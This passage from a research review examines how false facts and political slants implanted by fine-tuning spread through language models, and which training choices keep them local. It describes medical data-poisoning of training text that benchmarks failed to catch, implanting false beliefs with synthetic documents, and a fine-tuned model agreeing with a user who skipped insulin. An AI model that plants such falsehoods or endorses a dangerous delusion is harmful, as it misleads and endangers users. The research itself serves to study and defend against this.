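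An outside survey of political opinions also showed a smaller effect. Scores are positive when a model's answers are closer to those of Democrats and negative when they are closer to those of Republicans. GPT-4.1 started at +0.05 and went to +0.01 after right-leaning training and +0.07 after left-leaning training. The effect also spread unevenly across topics. After left-leaning training on economics, answers to one set of gun questions moved by 0.21, while answers about race in America and trust in science did not move.

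The researchers also tried putting five of the training examples in the prompt without any fine-tuning. On new economics questions, this worked almost as well as training. On criminal justice, left-leaning examples in the prompt had about the same effect as fine-tuning (+0.19 against +0.18). Right-leaning examples in the prompt moved the answers slightly to the left (+0.11), while fine-tuning on the full set moved them well to the right (−0.31). Lampinen and colleagues had found that invented facts carried over to more of the related questions when given in the prompt than when taught by fine-tuning, but it seems that a political slant can carry over better through fine-tuning.

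### Opinions and facts about politics

The 200 slanted economics answers share an outlook, and a model can predict them better by adopting it. A false political fact, such as the claim that Kansas voters approved an anti-abortion amendment, pairs a cue with a single answer, so adopting a new outlook would help the model much less.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* compares training on conversations with training on documents. The conversations expressed liberal or conservative beliefs. The shift they caused faded as the questions moved further from the training, from direct political questions to a broader worldview, but the training still changed the models' behaviour on a practical task that measured gender bias. Facts implanted through documents didn't change behaviour on practical tasks, even though some concerned contentious subjects such as factory farming and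 the gig economy, so a contentious subject was evidently not enough to make the facts spread that far.

The two halves also differ in format, since one used conversations and the other documents. Results from Slocum and colleagues make format a less likely explanation, though they do not rule it out. Slocum and colleagues implanted a false fact through invented conversations. This worked about as well as documents when the model trained on both sides of the exchange, and less well when it trained only on the assistant's replies. Conversations therefore have no obvious advantage in getting a claim accepted, but this comparison does not show whether they make it spread more.

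### Food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine

Graham and colleagues also tested a scientific subject, and this experiment includes some questions about religion. They answered 100 questions about food safety in three ways: accurately and plainly, accurately but in the style of a wellness magazine, and with pseudoscience. A judge then rated replies on other subjects from 0 (rigorous) to 1 (credulous). These are the changes from the original model:

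| Questions about | Accurate, plain | Accurate, wellness style | Pseudoscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | −0.06 | +0.49 | +0.88 |
| Religion | −0.11 | +0.49 | +0.82 |
| Hiring | −0.12 | +0.47 | +0.79 |
| Neutral matters (control) | −0.27 | +0.27 | +0.59 |

After fine-tuning on advice about food, the models' answers about religion were rated more credulous, but the ratings for the control questions shifted too, which they hardly did in the political experiment. The judge may be rating vocabulary, since a model that has picked up the language of purity and balance will probably use it even about jigsaw puzzles. Ratings for religion also shifted about as much as those for health and hiring, so the data give no reason to think religion is especially vulnerable.

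More worryingly, the fine-tuned models pushed back less when a user described a dangerous delusion. The original model scored 0.74 for pushing back, compared with 0.58 after training on accurate advice in the wellness style and 0.10 after training on pseudoscience. When a user said that blocked chakras cause type 1 diabetes and that they were skipping their insulin, the model trained on pseudoscience agreed with them. Checking the training data for false claims would not have flagged the wellness version, because every statement about food in it was accurate.

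Religion has the least evidence of the four subjects, with 25 invented facts, 25 stereotypes about believers and atheists, and the 15 questions behind its row in the table. None of this evidence comes from teaching a model something false about a real religion's history or doctrine.

### Medical falsehoods in the training data

Researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital, simulated an attack on the Pile, a large public collection of training text, by adding false medical articles written by an AI model. They reported in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025 that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US government patient-safety service, likewise reports that a small amount of misinformation was enough to produce harmful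 models.

In a collection of 100 billion tokens, one part in 100,000 would still be a million tokens. By the earlier estimates for the two fine-tuning methods, that is 500 times what the Hoibalbali fact receives and a twentieth of a typical set of synthetic documents. However, the falsehoods were part of the original training rather than fine-tuning, so the figure cannot be applied directly to either method.

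Standard medical benchmarks failed to detect the affected models, according to NYU Langone. Similarly, scores on general knowledge tests hardly changed with the biased sentences. A benchmark on a broad subject has few questions about any one treatment, so a falsehood about that treatment affects few of the answers. This is partly good news for locality, because the other medical answers stayed the same. But the more local a dangerous falsehood is, the harder it is to find with questions that don't target it. The same team developed a check that compares a model's replies with a structured database of medical relationships, and in a simulation it caught 91.9% of the malicious content.

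The study has no non-medical counterpart, so it can't show that medicine is easier to corrupt than other subjects. Chen and colleagues come closer to a comparison, but they divided false claims by familiarity rather than by field. One set contradicts common knowledge, and many of its published examples are medical, such as the claims that vaccines contain microchips or that boiled garlic water cures COVID-19. The other set uses specialist terms from chemistry, biology, geology, medicine and physics, as in "Osteoblasts impede myelination". They tested 100 claims of each kind. The next table averages their results over the five models, in per cent. The "other name" questions use a different term for the subject, such as "immunizations" instead of "vaccines".

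| Method | Common, direct question | Specialist, direct question | Common, other name | Specialist, other name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 74 | 65 | 50 | 16 |
| Single-layer fine-tuning | 60 | 51 | 49 | 32 |
| Statement in the prompt | 92 | 89 | 85 | 53 |

The models learned false claims about familiar things slightly more easily than claims about less familiar things, and applied them to another name for the same thing much more often. They had rarely given either kind of false answer before fine-tuning, so the difference is unlikely to be because they already half believed the familiar claims. A better explanation may be that the models link "vaccines" to "immunizations" more strongly than they link "osteoblasts" to "bone-forming cells". Some of the gap comes from the questions. The other name used for tachyons was "hypothetical particles", which could refer to many other things, so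 a model that did not answer with the injected claim would not have been wrong.

### Subject matter or existing ties

The differences between these studies may arise because subjects such as politics or bias are special in themselves. Alternatively, they may depend on how a statement relates to what the model has already learned, including how plausible the statement was to the model before fine-tuning and which attitudes usually accompany it.

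Most of the evidence suggests that a fact's subject matters less than other properties, such as its slant and how plausible it already was. When the facts used invented names, which have few associations, results were similar across six subjects, though 25 facts per subject may be too few to reveal small differences. Training on music and training on economics produced nearly the same political shift when the slant was the same. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, the prior plausibility of false facts predicted much of how well they took hold. In the priming experiments, how surprising a keyword was predicted how far it would spread.

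But the two explanations are hard to separate fully, because subjects differ in what they are tied to. A real political claim is much more likely than a real claim about Roman concrete to come with a set of attitudes. Someone deciding which models to test most carefully could sensibly start with those trained on political or social material, even if the subject is only a sign of the underlying cause.

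Existing experiments were not designed to answer this question. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* used the same recipe, normally with 40,000 documents each, for false facts about the Kansas vote, the approval of an ALS drug, cakes, Roman concrete and an "ignore below" comment. This keeps the amount of training equal across subjects, but each subject has only one fact, so any difference between politics and medicine could reflect the particular facts chosen. *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, Le-Cascarino's small project on whether beliefs implanted with synthetic documents can be removed again, sorts the outcomes of insertion by the theme of the claim, but it has only 34 eligible questions. Even if these fell into just two themes of 17, each theme would have a margin of error of about 24 points near the middle of the scale.

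A better design would vary a claim's subject separately from its ties to strongly held views. In each subject, the experimenter would write some false claims that people feel strongly about and some that few people care about. In politics, these could be the outcomes of votes on abortion and on the colour of a town's buses. The experimenter would match the claims on the probability the model gave them before training, and use the same number of documents for each. If politics itself matters, both political claims should spread further than their medical equivalents. If the ties matter, only the abortion claim should change the model's answers on other contested questions.

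## Why does learning spread, and which training choices keep it local?

How far an injected fact spreads seems to depend on its connections to what the language model has already learned. A small mathematical model of memory shows how these connections can let the fact change answers it should change and also answers it shouldn't. It also helps explain why most ways of preventing unwanted spread have drawbacks.

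### A memory made of one matrix

Suppose that one layer of a network stores facts in a single grid of numbers, the matrix W. A question reaches the layer as a list of numbers k, which represents the cue, and the layer returns Wk. Another list, v, represents the answer. To store v under k, training adds a second grid to W:

ΔW = s × v kᵀ.

Here s is the strength of the update, and kᵀ is k written as a row, which gives v kᵀ the same shape as W. When another cue k′ reaches the layer, the output changes by

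ΔW k′ = s × v (kᵀ k′) = s × (k · k′) × v.

If every cue has length 1, the dot product k · k′ is 1 for identical cues and 0 for unrelated ones. Each question therefore receives the new answer in proportion to how much its cue resembles the trained one.

Let k be the cue for Blue Striped Axzazari and v the answer "Hoibalbali". With similarities made up for illustration, the answer gains this much strength:

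| Question about | Similarity to the trained cue | Gain if s = 1 | Gain if s = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Striped Axzazari, reworded | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.25 |
| Malaria | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| An unrelated topic | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.125 |

The same rule improves the answer to the reworded question and worsens the answer to the malaria question. Changing s scales both gains together, so no value of s improves the first answer without worsening the second.

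Control answers may stay correct even when learning has spread. Suppose the memory already holds artemisinin under malaria with a strength of 1, and the model gives whichever answer is stronger. With s = 1, Hoibalbali reaches only 0.5 on the malaria question, so the model still answers "artemisinin", although artemisinin's lead has halved. With s = 2.5, Hoibalbali reaches 1.25 and becomes the answer. If the model names a drug only when its strength is at least 0.8, any s between about 0.9 and 2 teaches the new fact without changing the malaria answer. A careful search for training settings could end up in such a range, and control queries that record only the final answer would show no change.

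The rule also fits the reversal curse. When we ask which disease Hoibalbali cures, the cue is v, so the output changes by s × (k · v) × v. This change is zero if the two names are unrelated. Otherwise, the layer returns the drug again instead of the disease.

With many facts, small similarities can add up. If a question has a similarity of 0.05 to each of 150 facts, their combined effect has a length of about 0.05 × √150 ≈ 0.6 when the 150 answers point in unrelated directions, but 0.05 × 150 = 7.5 when they all point the same way. Documents that share a theme are closer to the second case, which may be why 40,000 texts about cakes left such clear traces on unrelated text.

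Some editing methods work almost exactly like this. AlphaEdit, as Slocum and colleagues describe it, treats a weight matrix as a store in which the subject is the key and the new answer is the value. They had trouble with long sentences because the key also contains information from the words before the subject, so a wordy edit attaches the answer to the wrong key.

Ordinary training has no fixed s, because its updates are large while the model's prediction is poor and shrink as the prediction improves. A surprising answer needs a larger total update, which is consistent with the priming results. A real network also has dozens of layers with non-linear steps between them, and the cues change as earlier layers learn.

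### Two routes to a co-star

A real model can also retrieve a fact in more than one place. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on about 10,000 examples of 1,000 facts about invented film casts. They then processed some words of a test sentence with the fine-tuned weights and the rest with the original weights. Unlike methods that overwrite a model's activations, this leaves the earlier steps of the computation in place.

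The fine-tuned weights could add the new information while the model read the first actor's name ("enrichment") or retrieve it at the last word before the answer ("recall"). Using the fine-tuned weights at both positions gave nearly the accuracy of the full fine-tuned model, while using them everywhere except those two positions gave almost none. In some models and sentences, one of the two mechanisms was enough by itself. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in the older GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

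Results were similar for real and invented actors, and when the training shuffled the casts of real films. They also held for 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films, though each route was weaker there. (The test counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five choices for the next token, so it is generous.)

To separate learning a fact from learning to answer that type of question, the researchers then trained one model on sentences that had the right form but did not contain the tested facts, and another on the facts themselves. In Gemma and Llama, the fact-specific information in the recall route came mainly from the feed-forward layers and one attention matrix, the output projection. For the rest of the attention mechanism, training on the sentence form was enough.

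A single similarity of 0.5 between malaria and Blue Striped Axzazari is therefore too simple. The two questions differ at the disease's name but may be very similar at the last word, where the model is about to name a cure. Some of what a model learns from the Hoibalbali sentences is presumably how to complete any sentence about a cure, and that part applies to both questions.

### Raul codes in Java

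The one-matrix model predicts no spread between cues that have nothing in common. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that real models do spread facts between such cues, and that useful and false inferences may have the same cause.

Researchers fine-tuned five models on facts about invented people. Each person had one of five first facts, such as living in Paris, and each first fact always went with the same second fact. The training text gave both facts for 20% of the people and only the first for everyone else. In one version the pairing matched a real-world association, such as people in Paris speaking French, while in the others it was arbitrary, such as everyone in one place programming in Java. The researchers tested whether the models would extend the second fact to the remaining people.

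The score is the average rank of the predicted second fact among ten candidates, where 0 means the model's first choice:

| Model | City, real language | City, wrong language | Country, programming language | Profession, colour | Sport, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
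| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

A model that knew only what kind of answer to give, such as a colour, would score 2 on average by guessing among five options. Seventeen of the 20 scores for arbitrary pairings are better than that, so these false associations did spread, though less reliably than the real one. Qwen did not learn the wrong languages at all. The models' earlier knowledge that people in Paris speak French probably helps them learn the real pairing and makes the wrong one harder to learn.

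Huang and colleagues attribute the effect to how a transformer arranges its weights. Part of the attention mechanism multiplies by two matrices in turn, the value and output matrices. Theorists often merge them into one, since the merged matrix can represent the same functions. The researchers trained a tiny one-layer model in both forms. Both learned the training data perfectly, but only the form with two matrices extended the second fact to new people.

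The mathematical difference is in which solution training prefers. With one matrix, training favours the solution with the smallest entries, so any entry that the training data does not need stays at zero. With two, it favours a solution built from few distinct patterns, which means reusing one pattern for everybody in Paris. The researchers measured the margin, meaning how far the right answer's score exceeds a wrong one's, on a scale where every trained fact has a margin of at least 1. For a person whose second fact was not in training, they proved that

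margin ≥ min(√(m_train / m_test), 1),

where m_train is the number of people with both facts and m_test the number with only the first. If one person in five has both, the margin is at least √(1/4) = 0.5. With one merged matrix, the right second fact has no lead at all over the other second facts. The proof covers a one-layer model with fixed attention, under some regularity conditions, so it explains large models only by analogy.

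This process links the two facts whether or not living in a city causes the second. A training method that stopped models from forming such links would also stop them from inferring that someone in Paris speaks French. The training data can help models separate accidental links from useful ones, for instance by including people in Paris who use other programming languages.

The Hoibalbali dataset has only one invented fact per relation, so the invented things share few patterns that a model could extend to others. This may be one reason its control scores stayed flat.

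### Smaller steps

In the one-matrix model, the simplest remedy is to lower s. The nearest equivalent to s is the learning rate. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) show the drawback of lowering it. They taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts one after another, filling each batch with rewordings of a single fact. These are their results for training all the weights with plain gradient descent. The first two scores measure the overlap between the model's answer and the right one, from 0 to 1. For the loss, lower is better.

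| Learning rate | Trained facts | Other trivia | Loss on maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 12 |

Two learning rates below the first row gave the same scores as that row, so the model probably learned nothing at those rates. At every rate where it did learn something, it also forgot other trivia. With AdamW, a more common training method that adjusts the step size for each weight, rates above 5 millionths broke the model, making it worse on both old and new facts. Davidson and colleagues settled on acquisition rates of 2 to 7 millionths, which are close to that limit, but their models were larger and learned their facts together.

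In a different experiment, lowering the learning rate had no downside. Sutradhar and Roger wanted one model that would treat any false fact in a special prompt tag as true, so that researchers could change the fact without retraining. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on documents about roughly a thousand facts, with each document's fact in a tag at the start. The model was supposed to treat a fact as true only when the tag contained it.

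With the fact in the tag, learning rates of 60, 120 and 240 millionths all produced the same level of belief within 64 steps. (These rates apply to LoRA's small added matrices, so they are not comparable with rates for training all the weights.) Without the tag, belief stayed at the untrained level only at the lowest rate, so the higher rates spread the learning without increasing it.

The evidence for small batches is weaker. Davidson and colleagues preferred them after a search that also varied the learning rate, so their result does not isolate the effect of batch size. In the one-matrix model, a smaller batch increases the total push at the same learning rate. Each step averages over the batch, so cutting the batch from 32 sentences to 8 makes each sentence count four times as much in one pass through the data. If small batches do help keep learning local, it must be for a reason this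 simple model leaves out.

### Text that holds other answers in place

Another approach is to train on what should stay the same. Suppose the one-matrix memory must learn Hoibalbali for Blue Striped Axzazari while its answer for malaria stays as it was. The smallest change that does both is

ΔW = v uᵀ, with u = (k − 0.5 k′) / 0.75,

where k′ is the cue for malaria. The gain for Hoibalbali on the malaria question falls from 0.5 to 0. A reworded question with a similarity of 0.9 to the trained cue and 0.45 to malaria still gains (0.9 − 0.5 × 0.45) / 0.75 = 0.9, so the fact loses nothing. A third disease, with a similarity of 0.5 to both, gets some protection too, since its gain falls to (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.33.

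The protection depends on choosing a nearby example. If the extra text were about an unrelated topic, with a similarity of 0.05 to everything else, the gain on the malaria question would stay at about 0.5. This suggests that real facts of the same kind, such as "A cure for malaria is artemisinin", should protect nearby answers better than ordinary web text. Dang and colleagues' results fit this, since familiar facts of the same type limited the damage.

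Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) applied the idea to knowledge editing in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* by training on unedited facts alongside the edits. With this and one other change, ordinary fine-tuning matched or beat specialised methods on the combined scores of CounterFact and zsRE. Those benchmarks can miss a good deal of damage, so the result does not establish that the edits stay local.

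Ordinary web text seems to help with a different problem, the influence of a theme shared by all the training documents. If every document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by leaning towards cakes all the time. When web text is mixed in, that habit raises the loss on the web pages. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* added between 4,000 and 80,000 web pages to a fixed set of 40,000 synthetic documents. Even the smallest amount weakened the traces considerably. With 40,000 pages, the agent that read the traces could no longer reliably identify the training subject.

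The added pages weakened the false fact more in some models than in others. In a Llama model with one billion weights, 4,000 pages removed nearly all of the trace but also weakened the fact. Small Qwen and Gemma models lost less of the fact and kept more of the trace. Slocum and colleagues got better results by adding web text to 8,000 documents, which reduced the traces and left belief in the fact intact. The extra text also requires more computing, since 80,000 pages triple the number of training examples.

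Training on fewer documents takes less compute. When Slocum and colleagues cut the number from 40,000 to 8,000, their models became much less likely to bring the fact up, but their belief in it also weakened. This loss should matter least for plausible facts, because training on those had nearly its full effect on answers to direct questions by 10,000 documents. The researchers also penalised a small Qwen 3 model for changing its predictions on web text. This reduced unwanted mentions with little effect on how well the model learned the fact, but only when the penalty was very heavy.

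Sutradhar and Roger included anchor examples in training to show the model how to behave when there is nothing to believe. Each anchor paired an ordinary request with the original model's own answer, and the request had no tag, an empty tag, or a tag containing an irrelevant fact. The researchers added the anchors because the model often believed false facts even without the tag when they trained it on documents alone. This leak was 0.56 at the lowest learning rate and rose to 0.67 and 0.77 at the higher ones, compared with 0.10 for models that had each undergone standard SDF on one fact. Conversations of all kinds made up only 5.6% of the examples in the final mixture, so the anchors took up at most that share.

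### A tag at the top of the document

Slocum and colleagues' main precaution against intrusion was to start every synthetic document with the same short tag. They left the tag out of the training loss, so the model never learned to produce it. They also added one web page to the training data for every synthetic document. They wanted the model to learn the content of the synthetic documents but to produce such documents only after the tag, which no user would type.

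The one-matrix model predicts that this will fail, because the tag would weaken right and wrong answers by the same proportion. If the tag makes up half of the trained cue's squared length, a question without the tag loses about 30% of its similarity to the cue. The reworded question then falls from 0.9 to 0.64, and the malaria question from 0.5 to 0.35.

In the experiments, mixing web text into the training data and adding a tag mostly reduced unwanted mentions of the fact. Web text alone helped, and the tag helped more, especially on questions only distantly related to the fact. Belief in the fact stayed nearly as strong. The models also became almost unable to identify what they had recently been trained on when asked. A network seems able to learn a fact separately from when to mention it, which a single matrix cannot do.

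Several variations worked less well. Removing the web text brought back some of the unwanted mentions. Training the model to produce the tag weakened its belief in the implanted fact, particularly on questions about the fact's consequences. Some longer introductions, such as a summary of the document or a request for it, also weakened that belief. Even the best version mentioned the implanted subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

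Højmark and Scheurer dropped the tag because their models did not use facts during tests. This does not necessarily contradict Slocum and colleagues, whose practical tasks called for the fact. In a safety test, a model may have to recall the fact when nothing in the task calls for it, and a tag meant to keep the model from bringing facts up unprompted would make that less likely.

### Changing fewer weights

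Changing fewer weights should put less of the model's other knowledge at risk, and LoRA is the most common way to do this. In the trivia experiment by Lin and colleagues, accuracy on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general questions, fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA.

Part of that difference could arise because LoRA learned less. With plain gradient descent, it is possible to compare two runs that learned about equally well:

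| Method | Trained facts | Other trivia | Loss on maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.56 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| LoRA | 0.58 | 0.09 | 2.2 |

LoRA kept more of the other trivia but did slightly worse on maths, so its advantage is small and depends on the test. Slocum and colleagues also tried the smallest possible adapter, of rank 1 instead of their usual 64. It implanted facts poorly after one pass through the documents and strongly after ten. A very small adapter can therefore still implant a false fact if given more training, but their comparison measured only belief, not spread. LoRA's update is also a product of two matrices, a structure that spread associations in the theory of Huang and colleagues.

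In their larger study, Sun and colleagues reduced priming by discarding the largest few per cent of the weight changes at each step and keeping the smaller ones. The model still learned the new text. Between them, this method and the rewriting that made keywords less surprising cut priming by 50% to 95%. One possible explanation is that the largest changes mostly make a word more likely everywhere, while many small ones link it to its proper context.

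Lin and colleagues replaced one feed-forward layer with a memory layer, a pool of a million small slots. For each token, the model reads only 32 slots in each of four parallel look-ups. In the one-matrix model's terms, two questions that use no slots in common have a similarity of zero in that layer.

Training every slot that the new text read still caused severe forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The researchers therefore gave each slot a score and trained only the slots with the highest scores. For slot i,

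score = (c(i) / Σ c(j)) × log[(|B| + 1) / (b(i) + 1)].

Here c(i) is the number of times the model reads slot i while processing the new text, Σ c(j) is the total number of reads, |B| is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, and b(i) is the number of those batches on which the model reads slot i. With 1,000 comparison batches, a slot read on none of them has its share of the reads multiplied by log(1,001) ≈ 6.9. A slot read on all of them scores zero, however often the model reads it on the new text.

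Training 500 memory-layer slots at a time taught the facts at least as well as full fine-tuning and LoRA did, and accuracy on NaturalQuestions fell by only 11%. Some facts needed just 25 slots. The researchers used plain gradient descent for the memory layer and AdamW for the other two methods, which could have exaggerated the difference in forgetting. However, they report that the memory layer also forgot less when all three used AdamW.

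They built the memory layer into the model before its original training, which most teams can't do. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to already trained models. It also reports rapid learning with very little forgetting, whereas full fine-tuning learned little and badly damaged performance on school mathematics problems.

### Local and still usable

Any remedy that weakens a fact will probably reduce its spread as well. To show that a remedy does more than that, an experimenter has to test both for unwanted spread and for propagation to the questions that should change. Most studies tested only one of these properly:

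| Remedy | Test of unwanted spread | Test of the fact's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate (trivia experiment) | General benchmarks | Questions about the trained facts |
| Unedited facts alongside the edit | Neighbouring facts | Reworded prompts |
| Discarding the largest weight changes | Priming | Recall of the trained text |
| Sparse memory layer | General benchmarks | Questions about the trained facts |
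| Masked tag with web text | Mentions in distant and unrelated questions | Consequences, estimates and practical tasks |
| Fact in a prompt tag, with anchor examples | Belief without the tag, made-up names, general benchmarks | Consequences, estimates and practical tasks |

Combining a masked tag with web text has the best evidence as a way to store a fact in the weights. It reduced intrusion, and the same models used most of the implanted facts in estimates and practical tasks. But the tests of spread counted mentions of the implanted subject and did not check whether the models had lost earlier knowledge or begun to accept invented names as real. Some of the apparent propagation may also be recall.

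The method of Sutradhar and Roger passed a wider range of tests for unwanted spread. Their model kept most of its ability to tell real things from made-up ones, which standard SDF had damaged, and its scores on three general benchmarks changed by no more than noise. It drew on the consequences of facts that had not been in its training nearly as often as models trained on each fact separately, except when the fact described an event after the model's knowledge cutoff. It was weaker in practical tasks, where it often named the prompt as its source, and when a user challenged the fact. The user also has to supply the fact in every prompt, so the method sidesteps the problem of storing a fact in the weights.

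Sparse memory layers did best at preventing collateral damage, but the experiments did not test whether storing a fact in a few hundred slots also changes the answers that depend on it. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because if the model reads different slots for two questions, a new fact learned from one cannot change the answer to the other through that layer, even when it should.
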